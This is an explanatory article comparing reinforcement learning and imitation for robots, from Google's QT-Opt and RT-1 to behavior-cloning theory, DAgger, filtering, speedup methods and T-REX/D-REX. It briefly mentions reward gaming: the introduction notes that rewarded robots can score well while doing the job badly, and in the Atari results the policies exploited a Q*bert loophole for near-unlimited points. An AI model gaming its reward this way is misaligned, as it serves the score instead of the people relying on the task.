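# What Robots Lose by Learning from Imitation Instead of Reward: Exceeding Demonstrators, Learning from Failure and Collecting Their Own Data

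## How did Google's robots learn from reward, and why did they switch to imitation?

Robot learning means training a robot on data instead of programming its movements by hand. Most of it uses one of two methods. In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot attempts a task many times, gets a score for each attempt, and changes its behavior to score higher. In imitation learning, people control the robot to perform the task, and the robot learns to copy them. Google built a prominent system with each method. QT-Opt, from 2018, learned to grasp objects through RL. RT-1, a general-purpose robot model from 2022, learned by imitating people who steered the robots.

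Switching to imitation may have limited what the robots could learn. A robot that only copies has no obvious way to become better than the people it copies, to learn from a failed attempt, or to improve by practicing on its own. The switch may also have made the robots safer, since a robot without a reward cannot find ways to score well while doing the job badly. How much the robots lost, and whether they really became safer, depends on how the two methods work.

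### A robot arm and a cup

When a robot arm reaches for a cup on a table, a computer uses camera images to choose, several times a second, the arm's next small movement, such as moving slightly left, turning the wrist or closing the fingers. The robot's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. In the systems below, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it produces good movements. Learning from reward and learning from imitation differ in what counts as a good movement.

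In RL, good means a high *reward*, a number that scores what the robot did. For the cup, the reward could be 1 if the arm is holding the cup above the table at the end of the attempt, and 0 otherwise. Training changes the policy so that more attempts end in a 1. The reward is the same however the robot holds the cup, so the robot can learn to take the handle or the rim, or to tip the cup over and lift it by its side.

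Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation. A *teleoperator*, a person who steers the robot remotely, picks up the cup many times while a computer records each image together with the person's movement at that moment. Training then adjusts the policy to predict the movement from the image. It does this by minimizing −log π(a | x, i), averaged over all recorded moments, where π(a | x, i) is the probability that the policy assigns to the teleoperator's action a, given the images x and the instruction i. This quantity is zero when the policy gives that action a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. The formula has no term for whether the cup left the table. The policy learns the teleoperators' habits, such as taking the cup by the handle or pausing before closing the fingers.

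Many current robots run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the cup" and outputs robot actions. Engineers can train a VLA by imitation, by reward, or by one and then the other.

### QT-Opt: a score for every possible movement

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) taught seven industrial arms to lift objects out of bins. The input was a color image from a camera over the robot's shoulder, plus the height of the gripper and whether it was open. An action could move or rotate the gripper, open or close it, or end the attempt, which could last up to 20 steps. The reward at the end was 1 if the robot held an object above a certain height, and 0 otherwise. Each earlier step had a reward of -0.05, to encourage speed.

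A reward that arrives at the end creates a problem. When an attempt succeeds at step 12, what should the robot conclude about its movement at step 3? QT-Opt's answer was a *Q-function*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow if the robot takes a given action in a given situation. Training pulls each estimate toward a target built from the next one:

Q(s, a) → r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

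Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and r is the immediate reward. The resulting situation is s′, and the maximum is over all actions a′ the robot could take there. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later reward count for less.

In the cup example, ending the attempt with the cup in the air is worth 1. If γ is 0.9, a value from the team's own tests, the action before that is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.85, and the one before it is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Over many updates, the value of success spreads backward to the early movements that made it possible. Nudging the cup out of a corner earns no reward itself, but it makes a grasp likely, so its estimated value rises too.

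At run time, the robot took the action with the best score it could find. It could not score every possible action because there are infinitely many, so it drew 64 at random, scored them with the Q-function, kept the best six, and drew a second batch from around those six. QT-Opt used this search as its policy and had no separate network for choosing actions.

The robots collected and labeled more than 580,000 grasp attempts with little human help. A Q-function trained only on these stored attempts reached 87% success on objects that were not in the training data. The robots then practiced with the current policy while training continued, and about 28,000 further attempts, roughly 5% more data, raised success to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new attempts exposed actions the network had overestimated the value of, which let training correct those estimates quickly.

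The 96% comes from a test in which each of the seven robots made 102 attempts. An earlier system, by Sergey Levine and others, reached 78% after training on 900,000 grasps. It too had learned from the robots' own attempts without human labels, so the comparison does not test reward against human teaching. The earlier system chose whatever movement looked most likely to lead to a successful grasp, and did not plan beyond that. When the team retrained it on 400,000 grasps from the QT-Opt data, it reached 67%. The gap nearly closed in a harder test, where one robot had 30 attempts to clear a bin of 28 objects and grasped objects were not put back. Over all 30 attempts, QT-Opt succeeded 76% of the time and the earlier system 72%. The last few objects were usually small and often stuck in a corner that the gripper could not reach.

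The policy learned behaviors that no person had demonstrated and that were not written into the reward. It pushed a block away from its neighbors before gripping it, and knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. It opened the gripper to take a better hold when an object began to slip, and followed a ball that rolled away. These movements made success more likely, so the Q-function passed credit for the final reward back to them. In dense clutter, however, the policy sometimes regrasped again and again, which often worked but took a long time.

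Even for this one skill, the reward had to be designed carefully. In an ablation on the real robots, with camera images as the only input, the policy succeeded in 53% of attempts without the time penalty and 63% with it. Lowering the discount, another reasonable way to encourage speed, cut success to 28%.

### RT-1: 130,000 demonstrations

Four years later, *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented a robot policy trained by imitation. Six of QT-Opt's eleven authors also co-wrote *RT-1*, so the switch to imitation involved people who knew what robots could learn from reward.

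Over 17 months, teleoperators used 13 one-armed, wheeled robots to record about 130,000 demonstrations in mock and real office kitchens. Each recording was labeled with one of 744 short written instructions, such as "place water bottle upright" or "move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry". Nearly half of the instructions were for moving one object near another, and most of the rest were for picking objects up, putting them into containers or taking them out. A few involved drawers, jars and napkins.

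RT-1's network has 35 million parameters, which is small by present standards. It takes the last six camera images and the instruction, and outputs eleven values: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. The range of each value is divided into 256 bins, so the network predicts a movement by choosing from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains the teleoperator's choice. Once trained, the network issues three commands a second.

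Brohan and colleagues define the robot's goal as a high average reward, where the reward is 1 if the robot carried out the instruction and 0 if it did not. But they train only on episodes with a reward of 1. Since every training episode has the same reward, it provides no information about which actions are better, and the robot only learns to predict human movements. The researchers still use the reward to decide which episodes go into the dataset and to test the result.

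For comparison, the team trained two earlier designs on the same demonstrations: Google's BC-Z and a smaller version of Gato, a DeepMind model that handles many kinds of task. The success rates were as follows.

| Test | RT-1 | BC-Z | Gato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the training set | 97% | 72% | 65% |
| New instructions | 76% | 19% | 52% |
| Extra objects in the way | 83% | 47% | 43% |
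| New kitchens and counter surfaces | 59% | 41% | 35% |

The paper's headline claim is 97% success on more than 700 instructions, but the team measured that rate on just over 200 of them. The 76% figure comes from 21 instructions that combined familiar objects and skills in new ways. For example, the robot had handled the apple and had practiced picking things up, but had no demonstration of picking up the apple. Within those limits, the results are strong. Brohan and colleagues also paired RT-1 with SayCan, a planner that breaks a request such as clearing a table into about ten steps. Together they completed 67% of such requests, both in a kitchen like the training one and in a quite different one. With Gato in place of RT-1, the robot completed none in the second kitchen.

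### Why imitation?

Brohan and colleagues argue for diverse data and a network large enough to absorb it, rather than against learning from reward. Computer vision and language processing advanced, they say, once researchers stopped collecting a separate dataset for each task and trained large models on everything at once, but robotics had not made that change. They criticize both RL and imitation work for this, and cite QT-Opt as an example of training on a single task. They also see drawbacks in both ways of collecting robot data, which requires either "engineering-heavy autonomous operation or expensive human demonstrations".

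Their experiments support the part about diversity. When they cut the dataset roughly in half but kept every task, average success across the three tests of generalization (the lower three rows of the table) fell from 73% to 50%. When they instead removed a quarter of the tasks, which made up only 3% of the data, it fell almost as far, to 54%. If this result holds, a robot maker would do better to collect data on many tasks, even if that means few examples of each.

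Imitation has a practical advantage here, though this is an inference from the two systems and not an argument that Brohan and colleagues spell out. QT-Opt needed a test for success that a computer could run without help. For grasping, the robot dropped what it had lifted, and software compared images to check whether it had been holding anything. That test wouldn't work for "place water bottle upright", which requires judging the bottle's angle, or for opening a jar of pistachios. An RL version of RT-1 would have needed a way to score each of its hundreds of instructions, and each score might have needed the sort of adjustment that raised QT-Opt from 53% to 63%. With behavior cloning, a new task requires only some demonstrations and a caption. Because the caption describes the movement, it also links the robot's actions to language with no extra work.

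Google did not find multi-task RL impossible. Brohan and colleagues cite MT-Opt, a 2021 multi-task successor to QT-Opt, and a further paper in that line from 2022, the year of RT-1. So "the switch" describes Google's flagship model better than it describes all of its researchers' work. The RT-1 experiments also don't show whether reward or imitation works better, because both rival designs learned by imitation too, and nobody trained a policy by reward on the same kitchen tasks for comparison.

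The switch to imitation shifted human labor to giving demonstrations. QT-Opt took about 800 robot hours over four months, and the robots worked unattended on nights and weekends. RT-1 needed a person to control the robot for each of its 130,000 demonstrations. In exchange, Google got one policy for hundreds of instructions instead of one for grasping alone.

The first limitation Brohan and colleagues list is that RT-1, as an imitation method, "may not be able to surpass the performance of the demonstrators". They add that it cannot yet produce a completely new motion, only new combinations of what it has already seen, and that its tasks do not require much dexterity. A policy that learned from reward had found a way to make the ketchup bottle easier to grasp, whereas RT-1 had to draw its movements from those that people had shown it.

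### How Google trains its robots now

Google's newest robot models are VLAs built on its Gemini and Gemma models, and the company has published little about how it trains them. The dataset for *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combined text, images and video from the internet with recordings of thousands of tasks on three types of robot, but the team did not specify in its description of the dataset who or what was controlling the robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the on-device version of the successor, released in July 2026, can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. The model card for that version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists the training data as images, text, and robot sensor and action data, which fits imitation but does not rule out reward at some stage. Parada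 (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced a further version on November 10, 2026 as Google's most capable VLA. The clearest evidence comes from the service through which outside users adapt the first on-device model. Users send in recorded examples and get back a tuned policy, which limits improvement to "pure imitation", according to Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), a team from Berkeley, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, in *CLIFT*. When the team used the service with two hours of demonstrations per task, the resulting policy was still not reliable on a humanoid robot. The team then let the robot practice, used a reward model to mark which stretches of its behavior were better than usual, and sent those marks in as part of the training examples. After two rounds the success rate was close to 100%.

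## Can a robot that only imitates do better than the people it copies?

The RT-1 paper said that its model might not surpass its demonstrators, and two other companies now put the point more firmly. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, says that, at best, imitation policies "can only be as performant as the demonstration data". *KinetIQ Ascend*, from the robot maker Humanoid, describes speed and quality as "capped by the demonstrator". Both companies now train their robots with rewards, so they have an interest in the claim, but simple mathematics supports it for a perfect copy. There are exceptions, but in several of them someone has graded the demonstrations, and those grades act as a reward.

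### A perfect clone earns the average

Suppose teleoperators pick up a cup by the rim in 70% of demonstrations and by the handle in the other 30%. The rim grip works 50% of the time and the handle grip works 90% of the time, so the teleoperators succeed in 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62% of attempts.

Behavior cloning minimizes the loss −log π(a | x, i), averaged over the demonstrations. If p is the probability that the policy goes for the handle, the average loss here is

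−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the policy takes the handle 30% of the time (p = 0.3), as the teleoperators did. A policy that took the handle 90% of the time would pick up the cup in 86% of attempts, but its loss would be 1.64. Training would therefore make it use the handle less often, even though the handle is the better grip.

In every situation, the loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the demonstrators' frequencies. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the clone reproduces those frequencies. It begins in the same situations as the demonstrators and takes the same actions equally often, so it reaches the same next situations equally often, and so on to the end of the attempt. Its average reward therefore equals the average over the demonstrations, whatever the reward is. If one teleoperator succeeds 90% of the time, another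 succeeds 70% of the time, and each supplies half the data, the clone succeeds 80% of the time, which is worse than the better teleoperator.

The argument assumes that the clone gets all the information the demonstrators used to decide, but often it doesn't. Humanoid points out that an operator remembers what happened earlier and may view the scene from a different angle. If the network's input leaves out the real reason for a movement, training can tie the movement to some visible detail that tends to accompany it. The clone then fails when that detail no longer coincides with the need for the movement.

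In simulation, clones tend to score near their demonstrators' average. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, cloned deliberately mediocre demonstrators in two simulated locomotion tasks and seven Atari video games. The clone scored below the demonstrators' average in six of the nine tasks and above it in three. In the racing game Enduro it scored 83 against an average of 86. In Q\*bert it scored 1,014 against the best demonstration's 850, so even plain cloning can beat the best demonstration. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward, the demonstration scored 188 and the clone −116, a shortfall large enough to need a different explanation.

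### Why a real clone usually earns less

A real network makes small errors. Suppose it moves the gripper a centimeter too far to the left and tips the cup. The camera now shows a tipped cup, which may not appear in the data because the teleoperators didn't tip it. Without examples of this situation, the network is more likely to err again, and a second error takes the robot even further from the demonstrations. Researchers call this compounding error.

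Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage it can do. Let T be the number of steps in an attempt, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (wasted). Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses differently from the demonstrator, measured in situations that the demonstrator reaches. If J is the expected total cost of an attempt, then

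J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

The square arises because there are T steps at which a first mistake can happen, each with probability ε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. If T = 100, about half a minute at RT-1's three commands a second, and ε = 0.001, about one attempt in ten will contain a mistake. In the worst case that mistake spoils the whole attempt, so the average number of spoiled steps can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10 out of 100. For some tasks this number does grow with the square of T, so no proof can remove the square from the bound.

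The standard remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Researchers first train a clone on ordinary demonstrations and let it run. An expert then goes through the situations it reached, mistakes included, and records what they would have done in each one. The researchers add these answers to the dataset, train a new clone on all of it, and repeat. After a round or two the tipped cup is in the data, along with the right response to it. The bound becomes

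J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. When the expert can quickly correct the mistake, u is around 1, and the main term is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 instead of 10. When a mistake is irreversible, such as knocking a glass off the table, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The comparison also somewhat favors DAgger, because a low ε is probably harder to achieve in the messy situations a learner gets into, and because the constant may matter more than the main term when the numbers are this small. Still, DAgger beat the earlier methods in tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

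Both bounds start from J(demonstrator), so DAgger brings the clone closer to the demonstrator's performance but doesn't raise that limit. It also uses no scores, because the expert only says what to do, not how good anything was. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, write that such methods "neither require nor benefit from information about the cost of actions". Robotics laboratories often use a version of DAgger in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong.

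Later work has changed the picture of how bad compounding error is, in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the log loss can escape the T² penalty. Added up over an attempt, the log losses give the negative log-probability of the entire demonstrated sequence. Keeping that sum low limits the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the attempt, which is a stronger guarantee than a low error rate per step. If the total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and R, the clone falls short of the demonstrator by at most roughly

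R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of different policies the learner is choosing among. T has dropped out. For a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one, as long as the set of candidate policies is no larger. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T, and the shortfall grows with T instead of T². In tests with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly as the task got longer.

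These guarantees apply when a single network controls every step, the network can represent the demonstrator exactly, and the demonstrator always responds to the same situation in the same way. Human teleoperators vary in their responses, and Foster and colleagues prove that T² growth can return with such demonstrators. They also prove that DAgger-style methods cannot improve on log-loss cloning in general without further assumptions. Since practitioners keep finding expert corrections useful, Foster and colleagues conclude that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

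Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more discouraging result for robots. The log-loss argument holds only if the clone matches the demonstrator's action exactly most of the time. That is possible when the action is a chess move or one of RT-1's 256 bins, but when a robot can move any distance, a clone that should move 3 centimeters will move 3.01. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and the robot is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves.

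The proof uses two hypothetical robots whose demonstrations look the same. The corrections that keep one steady would make the other unstable. Sending no commands would be safe for both, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. Any simple policy that imitates the demonstrator will destabilize one of the two, and small errors will compound. The result applies to every method that learns only from stored expert data, including RL, so adding reward labels to the recordings would not help unless the robot could also practice.

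In an experiment on such a system, a policy trained by ordinary cloning drifted further and further off course. Sending random commands, or none, worked worse at first but ended up better than every learned policy. Two common techniques reduced the drift. One is to predict several movements at once and carry them out as a chunk. The other is a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into an action in several passes. According to another theorem in the paper, demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also avoid the problem. The exponential result is therefore a worst case for simple policies, and it helps explain why many current robot models use chunks and diffusion-like methods.

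### Averaging out mistakes

So far, the clone has picked its actions at random, choosing each as often as the demonstrators did. If it always takes the most probable action instead, it can do better than every demonstrator.

Suppose each situation has one right action and every demonstrator chooses it 60% of the time. A clone that samples actions in the same proportions is also right 60% of the time. A clone that always takes its most likely action can do better, depending on how the demonstrators' mistakes are distributed. If they err at random, the right action is the most common one in every situation, so the clone is always right. This can work even if they choose the right action only 30% of the time, for example when ten wrong actions share the remainder equally, at 7% each. But if the demonstrators always get 60% of situations right and all make the same mistake in the other 40%, the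 clone repeats that mistake and is right only 60% of the time. In the cup example, always taking the most likely action means always going for the rim, which lowers the clone's success rate from 62% to 50%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analyzed this effect in *Transcendence* and tested it on chess. They proved that a perfect clone that samples actions in the ordinary way never beats its best demonstrator, because its expected reward is an average over all of them. They then lowered the *temperature*, which shifts probability toward the most likely actions, until the clone took the top one nearly every time. This works like a majority vote among the demonstrators. It can also combine the skills of specialists. If one teleoperator is good with drawers but makes random mistakes with cups, and another is good with cups but makes random mistakes with drawers, a low-temperature clone can be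 good at both.

For the chess test, the team trained language-model-style networks on human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a cap. At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not play above its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players near 1500 make less varied mistakes. In their explanation, a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who slips a lot, but a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player who slips. In line with this, players in the games with the higher cap chose from a narrower range of moves in common positions.

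Most of the improvement came from avoiding blunders in a few positions. The average chance of winning, estimated by the chess program Stockfish, rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%. The team says that avoiding errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

This method doesn't rely on a score. The transcripts included each game's result, but only at the end, after the moves that the network had to predict. A robot could use the same voting method without anyone grading a demonstration, and it should help with shaky hands, lapses of attention and other accidents that differ from one recording to the next. It will not help with habits that the whole group shares, including those caused by the equipment, such as moving slowly because the remote controls are awkward. Robots also face a difficulty that chess players don't, because if half the teleoperators steer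 left around a bottle and half steer right, a network that predicts the average movement goes straight into it. The vote has to be between complete ways of moving, and a network that clones continuous movements doesn't automatically provide a list of them.

### Copying only the good demonstrations

Since a clone performs as well as the average of its data, an obvious way to improve it is to remove the bad data. Suppose a laboratory deletes every failed attempt at the cup. Out of 100 demonstrations, 35 successful rim grips and 27 successful handle grips remain, so the share of handle grips rises from 30% to 44%. A perfect clone of the remaining data succeeds 67% of the time, compared with the teleoperators' average of 62%, but using only the handle grip would succeed 90% of the time.

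To keep only the successful attempts, a person or program has to judge which ones succeeded, and that judgment works as a reward of 1 or 0. RT-1's dataset was filtered this way, so even this 2022 model, which learned purely by imitation, relied on a little reward, applied once before training began.

The quality of the demonstrations can greatly affect how often a policy succeeds. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, trained policies on a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a can to a bin. The policy succeeded 92% of the time when trained on demonstrations from proficient operators, and 55% of the time when trained on demonstrations from operators of mixed skill.

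Selecting only the best demonstrations also makes the dataset smaller. In the bound from Foster and colleagues, the permitted shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so keeping only the best tenth makes it ten times larger. The gains from selection can also be disappointing. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes a policy trained only on the fastest episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Those episodes were 1.5 times as fast as the collection as a whole, but the policy ran only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on everything.

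A less wasteful method is to keep all the data and tell the network how good each part is. During training the network receives an extra input, such as "good" or "bad", alongside the camera images. At run time the engineers set that input to "good". Amin and colleagues do this with the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action was than what the policy would do on average in the same situation. If the label simply records whether the attempt succeeded, the mathematics for the cup is the same as for the filter:

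π(handle | good) = π(handle) × P(good | handle) / P(good) = 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44

The network can still learn from the other attempts, for instance how cups look and move, without learning to copy them. Amin and colleagues criticize methods that give poor data little or no weight because they amount to filtered imitation. Their own labels come from a value function that they train on the outcome of each attempt, so their method also depends on a score, and they present it as RL.

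Selection can only favor actions the demonstrators sometimes took, because the formula multiplies their probability of taking an action by a factor that depends on the action's quality. If nobody ever lifted the cup by sliding two fingers underneath it, the probability of that action stays at zero, however good it would have been.

### Playing the demonstrations faster

Speed looks like the easiest way for a robot to do better than its demonstrators. Teleoperators tend to be slow, and a computer can send the same commands at a higher rate. In *SAIL*, Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran cloned policies at up to 4 times the speed of the demonstrations in simulation and up to 3.2 times on real robots, without RL. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) speeds up parts of the demonstrations and then retrains, which made policies up to 3 times as fast. Some also succeeded more often. The paper attributes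 the higher success rates to faster attempts involving fewer decisions, which means a smaller T in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

Simply raising the playback rate soon fails, however. Humanoid found that if the arm speeds up but the gripper can't close any faster, the arm pulls away before the gripper has hold of the object. To reach their speeds, Arachchige and colleagues had to train the policy to predict where the arm had actually gone, instead of where the teleoperator had told it to go, and use a stiffer controller that follows fast movements more closely. The robot slowed down for delicate steps such as grasping. The time the network took to compute the next movements also limited the robot's speed, since a robot that moves too fast runs out of commands before new ones arrive.

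Li and colleagues found a mechanical reason for the sudden failures. The controller in their simulations could move the arm at most 5 centimeters along any axis per command. If a teleoperator moved it 2 centimeters per command, merging two commands gives a step of 4 centimeters, which is within the limit. Merging three gives 6, which the controller cuts to 5. The training data then contain a movement that ends a centimeter beyond where the robot will be, and the clone arrives in a situation it has not learned to handle. Human operators used between a third and two thirds of the allowed distance, so there was some room to speed up. Li and colleagues' method merges commands only while the total stays within the limit, so it speeds up only the slow stretches.

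| Simulated task | Original speed | All commands 1.5× faster | All commands 2× faster | Merging within the limit, at most two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 92% | 87% | 60% | 96% (1.25× faster) |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 62% | 72% | 64% | 76% (1.49× faster) |
| Hanging up a tool | 16% | 8% | 0% | 24% (1.51× faster) |

When the team tripled the speed of every command, success with the can fell to 1%. Merging up to four commands at a time raised the speed-up to as much as 1.89 times, but success on the nut task fell to 61%. These gains are smaller than those of Arachchige and colleagues, probably because Li and colleagues kept the standard controller. The method could merge almost nothing in demonstrations from a machine that already used 95% of the allowed distance. It removes time that operators waste, and once that time is gone, the robot can only get faster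 by doing the task differently.

It is less clear whether a score is involved here. No one grades the individual demonstrations, but an engineer has decided that faster is better, which is nowhere in the data. For robots whose true speed limit is unknown, Li and colleagues suggest retraining at several settings and keeping the fastest one that doesn't reduce the success rate. Choosing between policies by their measured success is a very small amount of trial and error, carried out by the engineer instead of the robot.

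Some newer methods learn a faster pace from people other than the robot's teleoperators. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) learns it from videos of humans doing tasks with their own hands, and *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* learns it from demonstrators who perform similar motions faster. The robot may then move faster than its own teleoperators, but still at a speed that somebody demonstrated. *SpeedTuning* (2026) instead speeds up a cloned policy using RL with an explicit reward.

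### Inferring a reward from ranked demonstrations

Another way to beat the demonstrators is to work out what they were trying to do and then do it better. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations and trains a policy on it. In its usual form, this method doesn't exceed the demonstrators' performance, because it looks for a reward under which their behavior is close to the best possible, even if that means rewarding clumsy behavior.

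Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, got around this by using demonstrations of different quality, ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give each moment of a demonstration a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If R(A) and R(B) are the predicted totals for two demonstrations, the network's probability that B is the better one is

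P(B better than A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

and training raises this probability for every pair in which B ranks higher. The network must find features that increase as play improves, such as distance covered or enemies destroyed. If the trend continues beyond the best demonstration, RL on the learned reward can follow it there.

Brown and colleagues tried this on eight Atari games. The demonstrators were game-playing programs at early stages of their training. The team ranked 12 of their playthroughs by true score, but hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. The table gives scores in the real game. The last column is for a cloning method that is given only the screen, as T-REX is, and has to infer the demonstrators' actions.

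| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

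T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. The clone scored below the average demonstration in all eight. In Hero, T-REX scored zero, probably because the learned reward did not extend correctly to better play. In Q\*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, yet the policy found that it could repeatedly earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In a test with novice human players, T-REX beat the best human in three of five games.

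Rankings are a coarse form of score, and in the main experiment they came from the games' points. The team also tried rankings from paid online workers. These matched the true order for only 63% to 88% of pairs, but T-REX still beat the demonstrators in five of the eight games. On simulated locomotion tasks, the team ranked a learning program's attempts by when it made them, assuming that later attempts were better. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases.

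D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum's paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, doesn't need a person to rank the demonstrations. It clones the demonstrators, then makes the clone worse on purpose by replacing some of its actions with random ones. More random actions should mean worse performance, so D-REX ranks the clone's attempts by how much randomness was added. It then uses T-REX to learn a reward from that ranking and train a new policy on it. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored 77% higher in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and 418% higher in HalfCheetah. The average gain across the Atari games was 39%, leaving out Q\*bert, where the policy exploited a known loophole for almost unlimited points. In Pong it scored −9.5, while the best demonstration scored 14. These results are the best of three training runs for each task, and the scores in Hopper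 varied widely.

The paper also proves when such a method is certain to work. If the learned reward is wrong by at most e in any situation, and γ is the discount on later reward, the new policy beats the demonstrators whenever

J(best possible) − J(demonstrators) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

In this formula, J is expected total reward and d measures how far the trained policy's behavior is from the best possible. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the last term is 2. The guarantee then applies only if the demonstrators fall short of the best possible reward by more than 2 units. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat than good ones, and beating experts requires a very accurate reward.

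D-REX needs no labels from people, but it still relies on a score, which it gets by assuming that a noisier copy is a worse one. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this assumption may fail in more complex tasks, and that a reward learned once and then left fixed can mislead a policy in situations the demonstrations don't include. Its method instead tries to infer how skilled each demonstrator is. T-REX and D-REX are also not pure imitation, because in their last step both train by trial and error. In the Atari tests, the programs practiced for 50 million frames of play, which is practical in a simulator but would take a real robot a very long time.

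### The improvements within reach of imitation

A robot that only imitates can become more reliable than any of its teachers if their mistakes are accidents rather than shared habits. It can also have a wider range of skills than any one teacher by combining what each does well. With an engineer's help, it can carry out their movements without their hesitation, up to the limits of its motors and controller. If someone picks out the better demonstrations, it can beat the teachers' average by favoring those.

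A robot that only imitates has no dependable way to discover a movement that none of its demonstrators used. Networks generalize unpredictably, so a cloned one may produce an unfamiliar movement, and occasionally that movement will be an improvement. But nothing in cloning makes it more likely to happen again. QT-Opt learned to tip a ketchup bottle, which made it easier to lift. If RT-1 had done the same by accident, its training would have had no way to record that tipping helped. This also applies when working faster requires a new technique, such as swinging an object into place instead of setting it down carefully. If no teleoperator works that way, the robot has to try it, and something has to register that it worked.

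## How far past its teleoperators can a robot get with a reward?

Since 2024, several groups have trained real robots on demonstrations and then let them practice with a reward. Some groups describe the results as faster than human teleoperation or even "superhuman". The significance of these claims depends on which humans they compared the robot with and what those humans used to do the task.

### Three yardsticks

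Teleoperated demonstrations are the easiest standard for a robot to beat. Teleoperators tend to work slowly because laboratories want successful demonstrations more than quick ones, and *EgoSpeedUp* reports that even experienced operators can move less smoothly through the controls than with their own hands. A robot can therefore beat the typical demonstration just by leaving out the hesitation.

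An expert teleoperator who knows the equipment and is trying to be fast is harder to beat. Drone racing tests robots against such experts, because racing pilots always steer remotely and compete on speed. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) used RL to train a drone that raced at the level of human champions. Robot arms are usually compared with the fastest demonstration in the dataset instead, although the person who recorded it may not have been hurrying.

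A person using their own hands is the hardest benchmark for a robot to beat, and the one that matters to a factory. In *TouchBridge* (2026), which turns recordings of human hands into training data for robots, collecting a demonstration took 81.7 seconds by teleoperation and about 12 seconds by hand. A robot twice as fast as those teleoperators would still take more than three times as long as a person working by hand.

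How far a robot can get past its teleoperators depends on the task and the tool. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* estimates that people moving a hand-held gripper directly would carry out teleoperators' arm movements 1.57 times as fast around grasps and releases, and 1.28 times as fast in between.

### RL Token: practicing the hardest few seconds

The most informative timing for a robot arm comes from *RL Token* (2026), in which Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence let a robot practice only the most delicate part of a task. RL Token keeps the VLA fixed during practice and trains two small networks alongside it, whereas the company's earlier method, RECAP, retrains an entire VLA on a large amount of experience.

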